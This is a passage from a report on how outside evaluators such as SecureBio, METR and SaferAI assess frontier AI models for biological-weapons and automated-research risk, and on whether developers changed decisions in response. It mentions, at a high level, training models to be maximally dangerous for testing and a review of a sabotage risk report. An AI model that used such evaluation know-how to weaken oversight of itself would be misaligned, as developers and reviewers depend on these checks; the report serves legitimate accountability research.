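It is also unclear how much control OpenAI had over that assessment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract extracts that require outside testers to get written approval before publishing and treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews what testers plan to publish for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Under SecureBio's principles, however, developers can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio may have negotiated different terms, or OpenAI may have approved what SecureBio wrote.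 A reader could ask which terms applied.

SaferAI's rating for reproducibility is "good" mainly because readers can dispute its individual numbers. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues promised to publish the code for their simulated experts "in the near future", so anyone who wants to repeat those estimates will need to check whether it is available. Murray and colleagues also advise against basing decisions on the exact totals, so a SaferAI figure is better for finding which step is in dispute than for showing that a developer's total is wrong.

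In their RAND paper, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments relying on tacit knowledge and poor benchmarks may create false confidence, and so make the use of biological weapons more likely. The paper has no risk figure to compare with a developer's, but a reader can use its argument to question a developer's claim that beginners would fail because laboratory skills are hard to learn from text. A reader can use Ho and Berg's article in a similar way when a developer relies on a benchmark score.

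### What developers did when outsiders disagreed

Citing an outside assessment in a safety report shows only that the developer considered it worth mentioning. To show that the assessment changed a decision, we would need evidence of what the developer had planned, and that it then changed a safeguard, a threshold or a release date because of the finding. Most public cases lack this evidence.

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss comes closest. Before releasing it, OpenAI trained versions to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside reviewers examined the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI then changed the final training process, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The timing of the review was important because a company can't recall a model that people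 have downloaded. But this account comes from OpenAI, which says the review changed the test but not the decision to release the model.

A clearer disagreement, between METR and Anthropic, was about automated research rather than misuse. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too crude, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if that had been the only evidence.

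METR accepted the conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research in a key field. It expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. The review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was already on the market. There is also no sign that an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), changed a decision, although Anthropic shared drafts and both organisations revised their documents during the review.

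OpenAI's system card has a section on SecureBio's criticisms of GPT-5.5. SecureBio's access ended on 9 April 2026, and on 24 April OpenAI added information to the card about safeguards for software developers' use of the model. The timing alone doesn't show that SecureBio prompted the update, and OpenAI's note on it doesn't mention SecureBio. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed or delayed GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol because of SecureBio's findings, although it may have made changes privately.

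Developers haven't promised to act on such findings either. Their Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes but don't replace them. It does suggest having outsiders repeat a developer's tests when a model scores just below a danger threshold. An outside check is most likely to change a decision in those cases, because a small error could put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

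Outsiders sometimes find less risk than a developer has prepared for. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards against the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would give such help to people with basic scientific training. In Anthropic's own trial, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which included Claude 4 models, later found no significant benefit from AI.

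Anthropic kept its protections, and it treats several later models as able to give significant help with known weapons. Relaxing the protections because of the laboratory trial would have been a mistake. That trial was too small to rule out that AI had doubled the success rate, and it tested models that are now old. It also measured a different step from the other trial, which covered planning. Someone who suspects developers of exaggerating danger to advertise their models might still see Anthropic's decision as ignoring good news. Anthropic could say in advance what result from a larger trial would persuade it to relax the protections.
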